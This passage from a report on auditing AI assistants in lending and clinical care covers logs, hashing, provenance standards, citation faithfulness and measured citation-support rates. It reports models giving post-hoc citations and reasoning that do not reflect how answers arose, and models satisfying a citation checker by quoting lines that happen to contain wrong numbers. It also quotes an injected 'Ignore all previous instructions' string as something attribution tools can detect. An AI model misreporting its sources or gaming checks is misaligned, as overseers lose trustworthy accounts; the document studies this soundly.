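| Retrieved passages | Annual report, filing number, pages 41 and 87, index version 30, text and hash of each passage | What did the model read? | An amended report may replace the evidence |
| Tool calls and code | (4.2 − 0.6) / 1.2, result 3.0 | Where did the number come from? | A calculation looks the same as a guess |
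| Output | "Net debt is 3.0 times EBITDA", with two citations | What did the analyst see? | The model's mistakes look the same as the analyst's |
| Human edits | 10:09, analyst adds "adjusted" and "excluding leases" | What did a person change? | The bank can't tell whether analysts correct drafts |
| Approval | Credit manager, 15 October, memo version 2 | Who accepted which text? | The manager may have approved an earlier draft |

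The log should contain what the software actually sent and received. Some of Khatchadourian's older logs gave the temperature as zero although the program had never sent that setting to Anthropic. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the logs didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. The bank could make the same mistake if its software extracted "3.0" from the answer and discarded the sentence around it.

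The vendor also holds some of the evidence, since it may add its own instructions and safety filters or send requests to different models. The bank can log only what the vendor discloses. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want audit trails to work across organisations even when each holds only part of the information. The bank would need a contract requiring the vendor to keep its records for as long as the bank keeps its own.

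### How hashing reveals later changes

A hash function turns any text into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters however long the text is. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a completely different one. It should be infeasible to find a second text with the same code.

A log can link its entries by including each entry's hash in the next. If H is the hash function and + means joining two texts:

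h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2 + h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3 + h₂)

Suppose entry 1 contains the assistant's output, entry 2 the analyst's edit and entry 3 the approval. Someone later changes 3.0 to 2.4 in entry 1 to bring the company under the bank's lending limit of 2.5. The hash of entry 1 no longer matches the h₁ stored with entry 2, so a checker can see that someone has altered the log.

An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate all the hashes after making the change. To guard against this, the bank can send the latest hash to its outside auditor every day. The administrator can't change the auditor's copy, so it would no longer match the rewritten log.

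A hash only helps to show that a text is unchanged. Nobody can recover the text from it, so a bank that kept only the hash of page 41 could prove that the amended page is different but couldn't recover the original. A hash also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Hashing doesn't always protect personal data either. Anyone with the hash of a bare creatinine value could hash every plausible value from 0.1 to 20.0 and see which one matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the value before hashing it.

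Hashes can also identify models. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. None of the other 15 providers and hosts they studied offered an equivalent. Ristea and Mavroudis propose that vendors run models on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a code for the exact configuration. A bank could then verify the configuration without seeing the model's parameters, but vendors would have to build the system and lack much of the infrastructure for it.

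### Formats for recording provenance

A bank or hospital can record this information using PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. PROV describes provenance in terms of entities (such as a filing), activities (such as a calculation) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In the debt example, the analyst was responsible for the calculation, which used two passages and generated a ratio. A program could follow these links from the credit memo back to the annual report.

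PROV can record that a ratio came from page 41 of a document, but it would record the same link if page 41 contradicted the ratio. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, argues that records for language models also need to cover whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim and how that evidence influenced the input to a tool.

Many hospitals exchange data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a chart into units called resources, such as a single laboratory result. Two kinds of resource are useful for audits:

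- **AuditEvent** records activity in a system, such as the assistant's account reading the creatinine result at 10:02.
- **Provenance** records how a resource came about. For the apixaban order, it could list the laboratory result as a source and name both the assistant and the doctor.

A FHIR reference can point to a numbered version of a resource, so if the laboratory later corrects the creatinine result, the investigator can still open the version the assistant read. This works only if the hospital's server keeps old versions, which the standard doesn't require. The basic forms of the two resources have no dedicated fields for prompts or system instructions, so the hospital would have to store those separately and link to them.

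In finance, XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) gives figures in a company's financial statements machine-readable tags that identify the accounting concept, the company, the date or period and the unit. The SEC requires these tags in annual reports, so the assistant could log exactly which cash figure it used. Debt can be harder because someone may have to add up figures from several tags. Companies usually report adjusted EBITDA outside the tagged statements, since it isn't a standard accounting measure. For the ratio of 3.0, XBRL could therefore identify the sources of the debt (4.2) and cash (0.6), but the assistant would have to log the source of the adjusted EBITDA (1.2) separately.

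### Agents that take many steps

An agent that prepares the whole credit memo might search for filings, run code, save notes and reuse them days later. Each step needs an entry like the one above, and the entries need links between them. Suppose the agent saved "EBITDA is 1.2" in its memory in October and used the note for another memo in December. If the note doesn't identify the filing the figure came from, nobody can tell that an amendment in November made the figure out of date.

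*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes creating a record whenever information moves between parts of the system, such as when an agent saves a note. The record would identify the source passages and the writer. To save space, it would contain mostly identifiers and hashes, with the full text stored separately. According to the paper, this logging adds little delay.

The links also have to work forwards, so that after the amendment the bank can find every note, ratio and memo that used the old EBITDA figure. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that most work on provenance produces static logs that don't record the derivations needed for such corrections.

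Long logs can also have gaps that are hard to spot. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs by two small models. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only 24 runs, since the other 24 could have finished without tools. Comparing the records with a second log, kept by the software that ran the tools, caught the deletions in all 48.

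The bank could do the same by having its document search and calculator keep their own logs. This logging should run separately from the agent, because comparing these logs with the agent's would not reveal a fault that affected both. In Khatchadourian's test, the two logs shared a process.

### Why did the model write 3.0?

Even a complete log can't show why the model used the adjusted figure. An investigator could establish that the model wrote 3.0 after receiving the instruction to use adjusted EBITDA, the page with the figure of 1.2, and the calculator's result. But the model might have used the adjusted figure even without the instruction, perhaps because that page came first or because analysts' reports in its training data often use adjusted figures. Any reasoning the model wrote before its answer may be as unreliable as an explanation it gives when asked later.

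The bank could look for the cause by removing the instruction and rerunning the question, as in the car loan tests, but only until the vendor retires the model. For decisions that a customer or regulator is likely to challenge, the bank would have to run such tests before then and keep the results with the log.

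## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

A citation gives the reader a place to check a statement, but the assistant may have got the statement from somewhere else. An assistant that cites the annual report for a debt ratio of 3.0 may have calculated the ratio from the report, or it may have picked it up from a news story in its training data and added the link afterwards. The analyst sees the same sentence and link either way. An analyst who only wants to know whether the ratio is right can open the report and recalculate it, but a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan needs to know what led to the answer.

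### How systems attach citations

A model with no documents to consult can only recall references from its training, so it may credit a real author with an article that doesn't exist. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) report that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and invented titles.

Many RAG systems number the retrieved passages and instruct the model to put a passage's number after each statement. The software can reject any number that matches no passage, so that each remaining citation leads to text the model was given, but that text may not support the statement.

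A system can also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had ChatGPT answer questions without documents and then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. These answers were nearly as accurate as those ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages, but the citations fully supported only 26.7% of their sentences, compared with 73.6% of the sentences written from retrieved passages.

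Adding citations afterwards can work much better if the model wrote the answer from documents. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a small component that adds citations to another model's finished text. On answers by Llama-3.1-70B, its citations scored 59.8 on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision (defined below), compared with 59.7 for Llama's own. The component worked only from the finished text, so its score doesn't depend on how Llama arrived at the answers.

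A stricter method is to quote the source word for word. Software can then search the document for each quotation and reject any it can't find. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors by AI research agents, checks verbatim extracts this way. A match guarantees only that the words are in the document. The apixaban label, for example, contains the words "2.5 mg twice daily" whether or not the patient meets the criteria for that dose.

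| Method | What the software can guarantee | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference recalled from training | Nothing | Whether the source exists |
| Number of a retrieved passage | The passage exists and the model had it as input | Whether it supports the statement, and whether the model used it |
| Source matched to finished text | The passage exists | Whether it supports the statement, and whether the model ever had it |
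| Exact quotation | The source contains the quoted words | Whether they support the statement in context, and whether the model used them |

Systems also have to choose which statements to cite. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which should have a citation. People chose medical sentences over every other category. They chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time, while the model Mistral Small did so 48.0% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came within a percentage point of the human rate. The models were only choosing between sentences, so they may behave differently when they write a credit memo.

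### Citation recall and precision

The usual test of whether a source supports a statement comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, a source P supports a statement s if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The reader first fills in any missing context, such as who "he" is and when in "he was 25 years old". The test doesn't cover whether the source itself is right.

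Gao and colleagues turned this test into two automatic scores for a benchmark called ALCE. They use a language inference model, which decides whether one text entails another. A statement counts as supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, taken together, entail it. A citation counts as helpful if its statement is supported and either the passage is enough by itself or the other cited passages are not enough without it. The two scores are:

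Citation recall = supported statements / all statements

Citation precision = helpful citations / all citations

The table applies them to five invented statements from the borrower's credit memo. Page 3 of the annual report is a letter from the chair that contains no figures or plans.

| Statement | Cited source | Supported? | Helpful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt was $4.2 billion | Page 87 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
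| Cash was $0.6 billion | Pages 87 and 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Adjusted EBITDA was $1.2 billion | Pages 41 and 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The loan agreement limits net debt to 3.25 times EBITDA | Loan agreement and page 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The company will repay $1 billion of debt next year | Page 3 | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/8, or 50%. The low precision mostly wastes the analyst's time, because page 3 is cited repeatedly for no reason. The gap in recall could do more harm if the bank approved the loan because of the repayment that page 3 doesn't mention. The scores give every statement equal weight, so recall would still be 80% if the unsupported statement were irrelevant to the loan.

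### Support without faithfulness

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited passage supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. For example, a model can name the capital of Germany without using any source, then cite a passage that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation.

The researchers tested for this with Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write cited answers. The model first answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase contained no useful information, so a model that cites what it used should have ignored it.

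When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates come from a test designed to provoke the behaviour, so they don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result with a run without the added words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited his biography. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the biography was still available.

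When words were added to relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 3% on a set that used other web pages. Without the added words, it never moved. Passages that the answer already cited elsewhere appeared among the citations in 79% to 90% of cases with the added words and in 100% without them, which casts doubt on high rates for such passages. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues report is hard to interpret because it has no comparison without the added words.

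Khan and Bhuyan also concede that their results can be read another way. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The model may also have used the right passage and then attached the wrong number. The test is good evidence that the choice of citation can depend on matching words, but weaker evidence that the answer came from the model's memory.

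In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal calculations between the two runs. The results also suggest that matching matters, because the decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name from the question, such as Uganda, appeared in the document. The calculations made as the model wrote the answer were not among those that most affected this decision. Citing may therefore run in parallel with answering, at least in this small model and with one-sentence documents.

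Training a model to find correct answers doesn't appear to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the questions about web pages. The rewards did not depend on the citations, so the training did not reinforce citing the right passage.

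### Answers from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test more directly whether an answer comes from the passages. They find a value that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it has used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it has used its memory. For one question, they changed the year the Seljuk Empire began from 1037, the true date, to 1866. The model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

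Across six open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers came from memory. Most of the values replaced in the passages were dates, which the researchers usually moved by 18 to 40 years. When they moved the dates by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for another. Some of the answers from memory at the higher rates therefore reflect models rejecting implausible dates, which is often sensible. A model that followed its altered passages wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967, and its citation faithfully showed where that answer came from.

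The presence of a citation didn't indicate whether an answer came from memory. The four larger models included citations in 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about the same as for their other answers. Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

Abbas and colleagues argue that no support checker could do this, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This holds in ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually match. But in their experiment the altered passages contradicted every answer from memory, so a good checker should have flagged those answers. The result therefore also shows that these checkers were poor at spotting a wrong number.

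Much the same situation as in this experiment arises in a hospital whenever a source changes. If the FDA changed the creatinine threshold for apixaban, the hospital would load the new label, but the assistant might still apply the old threshold and cite the new label. A doctor who opened the link could catch the mistake. The hospital could also test for it in advance by changing the threshold in a copy of the label and checking whether the assistant applies the changed threshold.

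The risk depends on what the model learned in training. In the test, Qwen2.5-7B drew on memory for 13.2% of the values it could produce without any passages, compared with 2.9% of the values it couldn't. A model is unlikely to have learned a private patient's creatinine, but it may well have learned a common drug's label or a large company's accounts for last year. The rate generally rose with size within the Qwen family, but the study covered only small models, so it doesn't show whether the rise continues in the much larger models that hospitals and banks can buy.

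### Tracing an answer by removing passages

Instead of asking the model for citations, an auditor can remove parts of its input and measure the effect. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this context attribution. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the input documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the sources, each with a probability of one half.
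3. Calculate the probability that the model would still write the same statement.
4. Repeat with other random selections.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sources remain.

The formula is a surrogate model, an approximation that is much easier to understand than the language model. It gives each source a weight w and adds the weights of the remaining sources to a constant b. The sum predicts the logit of the probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)). A logit suits a sum better than a probability does because it can take any value, not just those between 0 and 1.

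Suppose the debt-ratio assistant has three sentences as input. The fitted formula has a constant of −5 and gives a weight of 4 to the sentence with EBITDA, 4 to the sentence with debt and cash, and 0 to a sentence from the chair's letter. With all three sentences, the logit of writing "3.0" is:

−5 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 3, so p ≈ 0.95

Without the EBITDA sentence it is:

−5 + 4 + 0 = −1, so p ≈ 0.27

The weights show that the answer depends on both financial sentences and not on the letter. In a long document, most sentences have little effect on a given statement, so ContextCite fits the formula with LASSO, which sets many of the weights to zero. In one example from the paper, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would take 98.

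The researchers used between 32 and 256 removals, each of which requires an extra pass through the model. A bank might accept that much computation for a disputed loan but not for every sentence of every memo. The method also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its own text. According to Abbas and colleagues, users of the leading closed models can't get the probabilities needed to compare answers with and without the documents. A bank may therefore be able to use such methods only on a model it runs itself.

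ContextCite can find things that a support check would miss. If the assistant misread a table and wrote that EBITDA was 2.1, a support check would show only that nothing in the filing backs the statement, while ContextCite could point to the misread table. It can also find text planted to manipulate the model, such as "Ignore all previous instructions". In the researchers' tests, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

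Removing a passage to test whether an answer depended on it works less well when the model learned the same information in training. For example, removing the apixaban label may have little effect if the model had already learned the dosing rule, even if it also read the label. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested ContextCite and three other methods and found their scores unreliable in such cases. A low score can mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it. In the altered-passage test by Abbas and colleagues, ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from the model's memory.

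### Cheaper methods since ContextCite

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that requires less computation. It uses attention weights, which a model already computes to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model has many sets of these weights, and some indicate influence better than others. AT2 uses removals on training examples to learn how much to rely on each set. It can then score influence on new answers without further removals, about as accurately as methods that perform removals for every answer.

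The passages that influence an answer often support it too, so they can make good citations. *SelfCite* (2025) tested whether the sentences ContextCite picked out supported the answer. Over five sets of questions on long documents, ContextCite averaged an F1 of 64.3 with 32 removals and 68.9 with 256, though more removals take more computation. GPT-4o, which wrote its own citations, scored 65.6.

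*Tokengeist* (2026) traces an agent's result back through earlier turns of a conversation. This would help if the agent had copied EBITDA into a note and later used that figure to calculate a ratio. The method can use ContextCite at each step, but every call then takes 64 passes through the model, compared with one using attention weights.

None of these methods reliably shows whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods, and the best ones measured how removing the passages changed the model's probabilities for the disputed value. Even so, more than half of the answers their detector flagged as coming from memory had come from the passages, so an analyst who followed up every flag would spend most of the time checking sound citations.

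### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might take this as an account of how they reached the answer. Research from 2023 had already cast doubt on this. According to Wallat and colleagues, it found that models relied heavily on their written steps in some tasks but produced them after the fact in others.

One common test is to ask a model the same question with and without written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have made no difference. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same when the model already leaned strongly towards one of them, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when it leaned only weakly. Whether the answer changes therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful.

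Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study called VERITAS, which found that the written reasoning of two search agents didn't always match the searches they ran, the information they retrieved or the answers they gave. An auditor can detect some of these mismatches from a log. If the reasoning mentions a search for an amended filing, the log will show whether the agent ran one. But if the agent writes "I used adjusted EBITDA because lenders prefer it", the log can't show whether that was the real reason.

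AT2 offers a partial check by estimating which sentences of the written reasoning influenced the answer. If the sentence about lenders had no influence, the bank would have reason to doubt that it explains the answer. Even if it did have an influence, the model might have favoured adjusted EBITDA for another reason and written the sentence to fit. It is safer to treat written reasoning as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input, as in the car loan example.

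### Calculated figures

A calculated figure needs more than a source because it may not appear in any document. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three films that run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A source with those times supports a total of 558 minutes only if the reader adds them up, knows that the three films form the trilogy in question and assumes that all the times are for the cinema versions.

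The debt ratio requires the same kind of work with the figures on pages 41 and 87, and different methods can give the same result. Suppose the company also has $0.6 billion in short-term investments and the filing gives unadjusted EBITDA of $1.0 billion on page 41. An assistant that counted the investments as cash and used unadjusted EBITDA would get:

(4.2 − 0.6 − 0.6) / 1.0 = 3.0

That is the same ratio you get from net debt and adjusted EBITDA. Both calculations could cite the same two pages but would give different ratios if the company sold its investments to buy a factory. The assistant therefore has to show the formula as well as the sources.

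A citation for a calculated number should also show the formula the software actually ran. A model can write a correct formula next to a number it guessed or copied from a press release. If a calculator or short program computes the result and the system inserts it into the sentence, the analyst knows that the formula produced the number. The analyst can then check each input against its page and rerun the calculation with, for example, another definition of debt.

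### When is support enough?

There is a good argument that readers should care about support, not faithfulness. A doctor who opens the apixaban label, finds the dosing rule and checks it against the chart has good grounds for the dose, even if the model produced it from memory. People also cite sources for things they already knew, and nobody considers that dishonest if the source is sound. A hospital can measure support with people or software, whereas methods for measuring faithfulness are expensive and often unreliable.

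The argument works for a single statement that the reader can check, but less well for a whole recommendation, because a support check covers only what the assistant wrote. If the apixaban assistant left out the itraconazole, citation recall and precision could still be 100%. A model that chooses an answer first and then looks for passages that support it seems especially likely to leave out contrary evidence.

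Faithful citations wouldn't solve this either, because they show what the model used, not what it ignored. The hospital would need to know whether the assistant had retrieved the medication list. If it had, the hospital could add itraconazole to the list in a test chart for a patient who doesn't take it and see whether the suggestion changes. If it doesn't change, the assistant is ignoring the interaction.

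A supporting citation is also not enough when the law requires the actual reasons for a decision, as US credit law does, and European data protection law does for automated decisions. In the car loan case, the letter wrongly gave a new job as the reason for the refusal, yet a citation to the application would have passed any support check. An applicant can check how long they have been in a job, but can't tell from the letter whether that affected the decision.

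## How often do cited sources support the claims?

How often cited sources support the claims depends heavily on the task. In the newest large test of health answers, the cited web pages supported a little over half of the statements that cited them. Summaries of a patient's own record usually contain few unsupported statements, but they can leave out important facts. There is little direct evidence on citation support in finance, because most financial benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) grade the answer rather than its source.

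### Health answers that cite web pages

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and received an overview for 3,481 of them. They used HallOumi, a model trained to check text against source documents, to compare each cited statement with the pages it cited. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could assess as supported. After correcting for HallOumi's mistakes, the researchers estimated that 56.7% were supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

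Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting them as unsupported, as citation recall does, would lower the corrected figure to about 40%. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction. A lack of support doesn't necessarily make a statement false, so the researchers measured accuracy separately. They had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The grades didn't correlate with the share of supported statements, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the others. A hospital therefore can't rely on a support rate to determine whether the advice is right.

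In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined a clinical tool that retrieves medical literature. They checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed no invented references, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They didn't test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims, so a hospital that buys the tool still needs to check this.

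SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline, does test this. Two of its developers, Kevin Wu and Eric Wu, and their co-authors described an early version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. The pipeline generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. The model under test answers each question and gives its sources.
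3. The pipeline splits the answer into individual statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources in the answer.

A statement passes if any source in the same answer supports it, even if the model cited a different source for it. This is more lenient than checking each statement against the source cited for it.

The published version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven models on 800 questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from the cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

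AI Overviews had a lower support rate than GPT-4o, which is now an old model. This doesn't show that citations have become worse, because the two studies used different questions, judges and rules. The type of question made a large difference even within the early SourceCheckup study. GPT-4 with retrieval did better on questions from Mayo Clinic and UpToDate than on those from Reddit, where its sources fully supported only 30% of answers. A support rate measured on questions from medical references may therefore overstate support for questions that patients write themselves.

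### Summaries of patient records

*CliniCIRCA* (2026), which describes a system for summarising mental health records, reports that a model judge gave all 52 test summaries the top grade for faithfulness and found only five distorted claims in total. A separate comparison found that the summaries left out roughly half of the medical concepts in the source. Summaries have to leave things out, so this isn't an error rate. But the judge assessed only the claims in each summary, so it would have given the same grade to one that omitted a recent overdose.

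In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences of generated clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

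VeriFact checks a summary against the patient's record, whether or not the summary has citations (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025, *VeriFact*). It splits the summary into statements and searches the record for facts related to each one, retrieving up to 50 per statement in the best configurations. Llama 3.1 70B then labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

In one example, the record supported 27 of a summary's 30 statements. One of the other three was that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the intubation was for a planned procedure. VeriFact finds the evidence itself, so its result doesn't show whether a link in the summary would have taken the doctor to the right note.

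*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) sets a stricter test for citations to patient records. The evidence must concern the right patient and hospital visit, and its timing must be consistent. The benchmark also credits a correct search that returns nothing, because an empty result can be evidence. For instance, the apixaban assistant should be able to cite a search that found no medication list.

### Company filings

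FinanceBench (2023), an influential set of questions about company filings, and similar benchmarks mainly test whether the answer is correct. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) and *Fin-RATE* (2026) do much the same, comparing a model's answers with reference answers and lists of key points. Under that kind of grading, a correct debt ratio could score well even if its citation links to the wrong page.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) scored models on their evidence as well as their answers. It tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 US companies. For each question, the model was given three pages and had to return a number, the page it came from and an exact quotation containing it, or reply "not found". The correct answers came from the companies' XBRL tags. Software checked that the model had been given the cited page, that the quotation was on that page and that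 the quotation contained the number.

On the 875 questions whose answers were on the pages, the share of correct answers with valid evidence ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%, depending on the model. Across all ten models, the share was 79.2% for current figures in the main financial statements and 41.4% for numbers in running text.

A valid quotation often came with a wrong number. On those 875 questions, the ten models gave 6,237 answers that passed every check, and 944 of them (15%) were wrong. For the most accurate model, Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 36 of about 760, or 5%. Of the 944 wrong answers:

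- 57% had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions
- 30% came from another period or column on the right line
- 13% were for the wrong item

For example, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145. An analyst who opened the link would find −2,874 in the quoted line and would have to read the column headings to notice the mistake.

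Nandula also told models which check they had failed and let them try again. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed and significantly increased it for four models. A model can satisfy the checker by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Letting models reason before answering significantly reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for four of the five ranked models that had this option.

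Longer answers are harder to score. *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,008 questions written by finance experts, each requiring calculations from two companies' quarterly reports. The experts also marked the paragraphs that supported each part of the answer. When GPT-4o wrote its answer and citations together, it cited 75.0% of the marked paragraphs, but only 46.9% of its citations were to those paragraphs. The 46.9% may understate how often its citations supported its claims, because it could have cited other paragraphs with the same information.

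Neither study tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so a bank that wants to know how often these models' citations support the claims in its credit memos will have to test them on its own documents.

### Types of citation error

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. The table divides errors into more types because each needs a different check.

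| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A reference to an apixaban trial that nobody ran | Look up the source |
| Real source without support | The chair's letter, cited for a debt repayment it doesn't mention | Read the cited passage |
| Partial support | A creatinine result, cited for "meets two dosing criteria" | Check each part of the statement |
| Superseded version | EBITDA from an annual report that the company has since amended | Look for a newer version |
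| Omitted contrary evidence | An apixaban dose with no mention of itraconazole | Search the whole record |
| Correct inputs, wrong arithmetic | (4.2 − 0.6) / 1.2 given as 3.5 | Recalculate |

Retrieval has made invented sources much rarer in tools such as OpenEvidence, but they are becoming more common in the medical literature. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

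Deloitte's health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador shows how such references can reach policymakers. The province's health department published the 526-page plan, which cost about C$1.6 million, in May 2025. In November, The Independent revealed in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan cited research papers that didn't exist. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan used made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with papers they hadn't worked on. According to CTV News, one nonexistent article supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province and overseas.

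The province asked Deloitte to check its work. Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* reports that the firm acknowledged the citations were wrong but stood by the plan. Its recommendations may still be sound, but readers can't verify a cost estimate that depends on a paper that doesn't exist. Firstpost's *After Australia, Deloitte’s AI scandal in Canada* notes that Deloitte's Australian arm had faced criticism weeks earlier over a study with AI-generated citations. Someone with no expertise in health policy could have found the Canadian errors by looking up each title.

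The other types are harder to find. In one example from Stanford HAI, GPT-4 with retrieval generated the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a source with the opposite conclusion. In another, it gave a recommended starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but the source covered only biphasic ones, which send it in both. A reader checking quickly might see the word "defibrillator" and accept the citation.

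A statement that cites a superseded source can still pass a support check, because it matches the old text. Support checks also miss omissions. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost, and incorrect statements for the other 11%.

The cause of an error also matters when fixing it. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) had reviewers rate the citations in 96 answers about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. When support was incomplete, the reviewers recorded whether the system had failed to retrieve the right document, had retrieved it but ignored or misread it, or had answered a question that the record couldn't answer. A better search engine would help only with the retrieval failures.

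Calculated answers can go wrong at several points. Long and colleagues classified the errors in 150 of GPT-4o's outputs. Citation errors made up 25%, code that didn't run 22%, and mistakes in extracting or calculating numbers 20%.

### Can software check the citations?

Looking up references, matching quotations and redoing calculations are jobs for ordinary software. Judging whether a passage supports a statement usually takes a person or another language model. Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements from AI Overviews. Their published totals give these counts:

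| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 |
| People: unsupported | 3 | 30 |

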